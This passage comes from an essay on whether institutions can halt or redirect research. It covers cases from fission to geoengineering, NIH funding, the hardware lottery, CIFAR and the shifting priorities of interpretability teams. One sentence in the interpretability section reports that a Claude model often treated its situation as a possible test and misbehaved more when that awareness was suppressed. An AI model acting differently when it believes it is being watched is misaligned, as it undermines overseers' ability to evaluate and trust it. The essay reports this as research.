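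Many of the protesters had expected this. The Stanford students wanted the university to keep SRI and control which contracts it accepted. Noam Chomsky, who sat on MIT's panel, also opposed separation because he thought military research should stay on campus, where people could see it. Both universities gave up whatever power they had to redirect the work when they let the laboratories go. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the researchers did not need a new employer, because they kept their colleagues, equipment and main customer.

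### Harvard's cancelled geoengineering experiment

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space, for example by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air about 10 to 50 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to release at most a couple of kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, most of whom had advised Harvard on the project, write in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that it would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind.

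The physical risk from Harvard's planned geoengineering experiment was tiny, but opponents feared that it would make geoengineering respectable and weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a test flight after Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups objected, although the balloon would have released no particles. The researchers suspended work in August 2023, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that Frank Keutsch, the lead researcher, had dropped the experiment.

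Campaigners claimed a victory in Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024). Keutsch gave a different explanation, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues" and that the field had expanded a great deal. Shaw and Stock wrote on Harvard's behalf in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the university's wider research programme on solar geoengineering would continue, and that the team's equipment would probably be used for unrelated studies of the stratosphere.

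Outdoor activity has grown elsewhere since then, but little of it moved from Harvard. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "Cooling Credits" to the public. It began its launches in Mexico in 2022, before Harvard suspended SCoPEx. Another company, Stardust Solutions, was five months old when Harvard stopped. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It hopes to sell the technology to governments, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), and planned to begin outdoor tests in April 2026. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) notes that a United Nations treaty discourages large-scale geoengineering but does not explicitly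 prohibit small commercial experiments.

Governments have also funded geoengineering research. In May 2025 ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, announced £56.8 million for 21 projects. According to O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, one of them, which the Australian government also supports, sprays seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to brighten clouds and shade the coral. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts this with the mood a few years earlier, when hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding.

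Harvard's decision probably delayed the measurements SCoPEx was meant to make, but it did not stop others from releasing particles. A company that sells credits has little need for careful data on how a plume spreads, and one that develops a secret particle has reasons not to publish its data. Outdoor work in the stratosphere has therefore moved from a university with an outside advisory committee to companies that disclose less. This is a strange result for opponents who wanted more public control, though they might answer that a Harvard experiment would have attracted even more money to the field.

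### How AI differs

None of these decisions stopped a whole research direction. Each applied to something narrower, such as publishing, a few risky experiments, new cell lines, the ownership of a laboratory or a single flight, and researchers continued with the rest. Restraint worked best when nearly everyone who could have continued had the same reason to stop. American physicists had such a reason in 1940 because of the war, and biologists in 1974 shared a worry about safety and depended on the NIH. When only one owner or funder withdrew, researchers usually found another.

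The physicists and biologists also limited what they asked researchers to give up. Breit promised authors eventual credit, and Berg's letter asked researchers to postpone experiments ahead of a planned conference. Joliot-Curie had no assurance that others would show the same restraint.

The table compares the conditions in each case with those in frontier AI.

| Research | Cost of carrying on | Commercial demand | Who could carry on | How easily others could tell |
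|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Low for early experiments, enormous for a bomb | Hopes of nuclear power | A few laboratories in several countries | Easily if they published, hardly at all in wartime |
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Just beginning | A small number of expert laboratories | Usually, since researchers wanted to publish |
| Embryonic stem cells | Moderate | Small and uncertain | Anyone with private, state or foreign money | Easily, from grants and papers |
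| University weapons research | High, but the military paid | One government customer | The same staff under a new owner | Easily, though details were secret |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for a balloon, high for cooling the planet | Small so far | Start-ups and governments | With difficulty for one balloon, easily for a lasting programme |
| Frontier AI | Billions of dollars a year | Very large | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China | Easily for data centres, with difficulty for the research inside them |

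Frontier AI is easier to restrict than gene-splicing was, because it is expensive to develop, while a biologist in 1974 needed only modest equipment. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a similar argument about the climate, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But the cost of matching a given AI model falls quickly, so a restriction that binds five companies this year might have to bind dozens in two years to prevent anyone from building the same model.

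Commercial demand makes AI harder to restrict than the other fields. Biologists accepted a moratorium before there was a biotechnology industry to oppose it, and within four years companies and universities were competing to make insulin. AI companies already earn billions of dollars, and no single funder has as much control over them as the NIH had over American biologists.

Few enough organisations work at the frontier of AI that their leaders could meet in one room, as Berg's colleagues did. But unlike those biologists, they answer to competing shareholders and, in the American and Chinese cases, rival governments. In that respect AI is closer to fission research in 1940, when physicists cooperated readily with allies and assumed the worst about Germany.

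Scientists who broke the 1974 moratorium would have gained little unless they published, and publication would have exposed them. But a company can use a forbidden AI technique in its products for months without telling anyone. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be easier to check than a ban on a particular technique, because a few researchers could test the technique on a small part of their company's existing hardware.

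## Can one organisation redirect a field by what it builds and funds?

An organisation that cannot stop others from working on a subject may still be able to draw them to a different one by paying them, giving them tools or data, or setting a problem that people become famous for solving. In 2009 a group led by Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. From the following year, researchers competed annually to write the program that best recognised what the photographs showed. Within a few years much of the computer vision field was working on that one test, although nobody had tried to discourage other work.

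### The cost of changing topic

Established scientists seldom change subject just for money. The NIH lets most applicants propose their own medical research, but it also sets aside money for subjects it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the calls for proposals on those subjects to measure how far scientists would shift their research for a larger grant.

Myers compared the wording of each call with the papers each scientist had already published. He gave rare shared terms more weight, since two papers about an unusual virus have more in common than two papers that mention cells. He then looked at who applied. About 140,000 scientists could have applied, and the average chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800.

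His method assumes that scientists trade money against familiarity. If a slightly more familiar subject raises the chance of applying as much as an extra $100,000 does, a scientist would want about $100,000 to accept a slightly less familiar one. Myers also allowed for competition, because a larger sum attracts more rivals, which puts some people off. In one version of his estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity led to 17.5 more applications per 10,000 scientists, while a one standard deviation increase in money led to only 4.1 more, even with competition held constant.

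The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) illustrates how small that move is with a researcher who switches to a vaccine against a different virus but keeps testing it in the same kind of animal. The calls mostly attracted people who were already doing similar work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

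Myers attributes the high price to equipment, which can cost more than $100,000 per item, and to scientists' expertise and preferences. His estimate may be somewhat too high, because NIH staff told him they often used the calls to fill gaps in neglected subjects, which some scientists may have avoided because they were unattractive rather than unfamiliar. The effect may also be temporary. Many winners went back to their earlier interests when the grant ended, as Dinerstein reports, so the NIH had paid for some different research without redirecting the field.

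AI researchers can probably switch topics more easily, because a new topic often needs only different code on the same chips. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024), Rajiv Movva and colleagues analysed about 17,000 papers on language models. Most of those from 2023 had a first author who had never written about the subject. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was surely a large part of the reason. But the newcomers were especially likely to write about applications and effects on society, so many of them may have brought language models into their old subject instead of leaving it.

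### The hardware lottery

Some ideas succeed because they suit the computers and software that people already have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives this effect its name and uses neural networks as its main example. Training a network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is good at long sequences of complicated instructions, but it fetches the numbers from memory through a narrow channel, so it trains deep networks very slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, carry out many simple operations at once.

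In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

Software also favoured symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers learned LISP and Prolog, languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. The quarrel over *Perceptrons* was therefore only one of several reasons symbolic AI stayed ahead for so long.

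A few organisations tried to build computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of these machines suited logic programs better than neural networks, and the machines had too few customers. Thinking Machines, which made one of the best-known, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. By Hooker's figures, a new generation of chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for uses that will last. Nvidia could afford to keep improving its graphics chips because people bought them to play games. Although it didn't set out to, Nvidia probably did more to redirect AI research than any funder of the period.

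Hooker worries that newer chips, designed for today's neural networks, will make other ideas more expensive to try. She cites the Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who tried to train capsule networks in 2019. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google had proposed capsule networks in 2017, partly to help a program recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle. The networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's own AI chips. They never caught on, even though one of the field's most admired researchers helped invent them at one of its richest companies. They might have failed even on ideal hardware, and Hooker admits such questions are hard to settle.

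*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models. It warns that chips made for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. This example is weaker because most text diffusion models contain a transformer and run well on the same chips. Google presented a text diffusion model in May 2025.

Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. This is easier for Google, which designs its own chips, than for a university department that has to buy existing ones.

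### The Canadian institute that backed neural networks

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported neural networks when few others would. Hinton has said that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). Yann LeCun, then at New York University, also took part.

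CIFAR's programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and paid mainly for researchers to meet and work together. Bengio told the Toronto Star in 2015 that Hinton could not have asked at a worse time. LeCun said the group had struggled to get its papers published and that CIFAR gave its members somewhere to exchange ideas.

In *Our Story*, CIFAR takes credit for "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence". The case for this is fairly good. In 2006 Hinton and two coauthors published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which convinced some sceptics that such networks could work. His students then took deep networks to the speech recognition teams at Microsoft, IBM and Google. In 2012 two more of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest with him. Their network got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up.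 Most of computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years.

But the winning network did not use the layer-by-layer method of 2006. It depended on Li's photographs and Nvidia's chips, neither of which CIFAR had paid for. A group outside the CIFAR programme was also very close. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained deep networks on graphics chips with ordinary backpropagation, and they won image-recognition contests the following year.

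Once graphics chips were fast enough, somebody would therefore probably have shown that deep networks worked, even without CIFAR. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess. It could have been longer if Hinton's students had chosen other subjects because they had no community to join. Companies such as Google and Facebook would then have had fewer people to hire when they became interested.

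CIFAR spent less in a year than Myers estimates it costs to get one biomedical scientist to change topic slightly. It could spend so little because it supported researchers who had refused to give up their subject, rather than paying others to switch to it. Better hardware and data attracted everyone else later. LeCun is attempting something similar with world models at AMI Labs, with far more money.

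CIFAR's success is also a biased example. Funders support many unfashionable ideas, and few people write histories of the ones that stayed unfashionable.

### Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network's internal parts compute. Chris Olah studied this at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Anthropic began publishing its series of papers on the subject, the Transformer Circuits Thread, in December 2021. Amodei has argued that the work could also help sell AI, because the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as whether to grant a mortgage.

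The main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of how this could happen. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so no neuron has a meaning of its own. A network of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 such pairs, each of which could represent a different concept.

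A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to untangle these combinations. It converts the activity of the neurons into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Researchers train it to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + *λ* × (sum of all the features).

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, with *λ* setting the strength of the penalty, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one concept.

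In October 2023 Anthropic used this method to find thousands of apparently meaningful features in a tiny language model. Hoagy Cunningham and other researchers outside the large companies had published a similar result a few weeks earlier, so the idea did not depend on Anthropic. But Anthropic could afford to try the method on a commercial model, and did so with Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. OpenAI published results from GPT-4 the next month.

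In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that Anthropic's monthly reports had inspired its own, and listed scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals. Because the high cost of training sparse autoencoders was keeping most outside researchers away, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free set for DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 2 models that researchers could download instead of training their own.

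The DeepMind team then tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a method that needs much less computation. To make a probe, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless prompts and find the weighted sum of neuron activity that best separates them. The team said it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now.

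That December Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team would choose safety problems in current models and measure its progress on them, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. He had been persuaded partly by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often treated its situation as a possible test, and when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this, it misbehaved more often.

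Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and that the team would focus on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising. Anthropic already used them in its monitoring, although the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

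No published count of papers seems to show how many groups changed course after DeepMind did, and there seems to be no survey of their reasons. Other groups' publications suggest that many kept working on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included new work on them from its fellowship programme. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues were still studying them in February 2026, though critically. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. Even DeepMind released a second, larger Gemma Scope in December 2025.

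The field is also too large for either company to close down. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, including Harvard, MIT and several nonprofits.

Some people still hope to explain whole networks. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in one open-weight model have a single main function. According to Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata thinks that he and much of the field had misread the evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Zvi considers this important but overstated, and notes that interpretability specialists were less excited than other AI researchers. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points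 out that Cammarata may be wrong about what his finding means.

If Cammarata is right, part of the case for sparse autoencoders was mistaken, and the early leaders helped send a young field on a wasteful detour. Free tools may have prolonged it, because using a finished set of autoencoders is easier than questioning whether anyone needs them.

### Do companies decide what everyone studies?

Companies now control many of the resources that draw researchers to a topic. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index*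 later reported that industry produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024.

These figures show who has the people and the computers, but not whether universities study different things as a result. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at the topics themselves. They used a program to sort the abstracts of AI preprints into more than 500 topics, and then calculated how varied the research was in several ways. One of their measures was

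diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic *i*) × (share of topic *j*) × (distance between them).

If a field divides its work equally between two topics at a distance of 1, its diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. If 90% of the work is on one topic, diversity falls to 0.18.

By this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, as deep learning spread through vision and language, and then stopped diversifying from about 2017. Klinger and his coauthors call this a narrowing, but "stagnation" describes most of their results better. Research that involved companies was less diverse on every measure and had more influence on later work. Companies worked more on advertising, recommendations and software for graphics chips, while universities worked more on health, law and ethics.

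The evidence that companies as such do narrower research is weaker at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each had published. Only 5 of their 18 estimates showed that companies' research was narrower by more than chance could easily explain. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. These universities may have followed Google and Microsoft, or the universities and companies may all have been chasing the same results.

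Their data ends in August 2020, before ChatGPT. Movva and his colleagues later found that universities published far more papers on language models than companies did, and that the gap widened in 2023. A company can still influence the universities' papers, because academics study the models it sells.

Economic incentives may produce too little variety in research. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers gain more from improving the dominant technology than from maintaining an alternative. If the dominant technology later runs into problems, everyone benefits from the alternative, but the people who maintained it receive only a small part of that benefit. A patient funder such as CIFAR can help correct this.

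### Leading a field or following it

Organisations that seem to redirect a field may only be the first to announce a change that many people have already begun. This objection applies strongly to sparse autoencoders. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were getting different results from the same model, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Two of the paper's five researchers were on DeepMind's team, so it is not fully independent evidence, but Smith and his colleagues said that parallel work had influenced their decision. Anthropic changed its priorities later still.

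A field can be ready to take up a new topic and still need one laboratory to start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose ten laboratories are considering a new topic. One will start alone, another will join once one laboratory is working on it, another once two are, and so on up to the most cautious, which waits for nine. All ten end up working on it. But if the second laboratory were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, only the first would ever work on the topic.

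The ten laboratories are almost identical in the two cases, so a small grant to the second one could redirect the field. The same grant would achieve nothing if several laboratories were willing to start alone, or if the third and fourth were waiting for five others to start first. This may be why small grants sometimes seem to have enormous effects and larger ones have none, and why a funder can rarely know in advance which situation it is in.

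CIFAR may have kept just enough people working on neural networks for others to join them when the hardware improved. The Swiss group's work suggests that at least one other laboratory was willing to start work on neural networks without them. Many researchers had lost faith in sparse autoencoders before DeepMind announced its decision, so the announcement probably changed fewer minds.

Someone could test this with Anthropic's decision of December 2026 by counting papers from outside the company on the topics its team has moved away from and on similar topics it never worked on. Furman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between stem cells and RNA interference. If papers on both sets of topics decline together, Anthropic was probably following the field. If they decline only on the topics Anthropic left, and most of all among researchers who relied on its tools or fellowships,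 it was probably leading the field.
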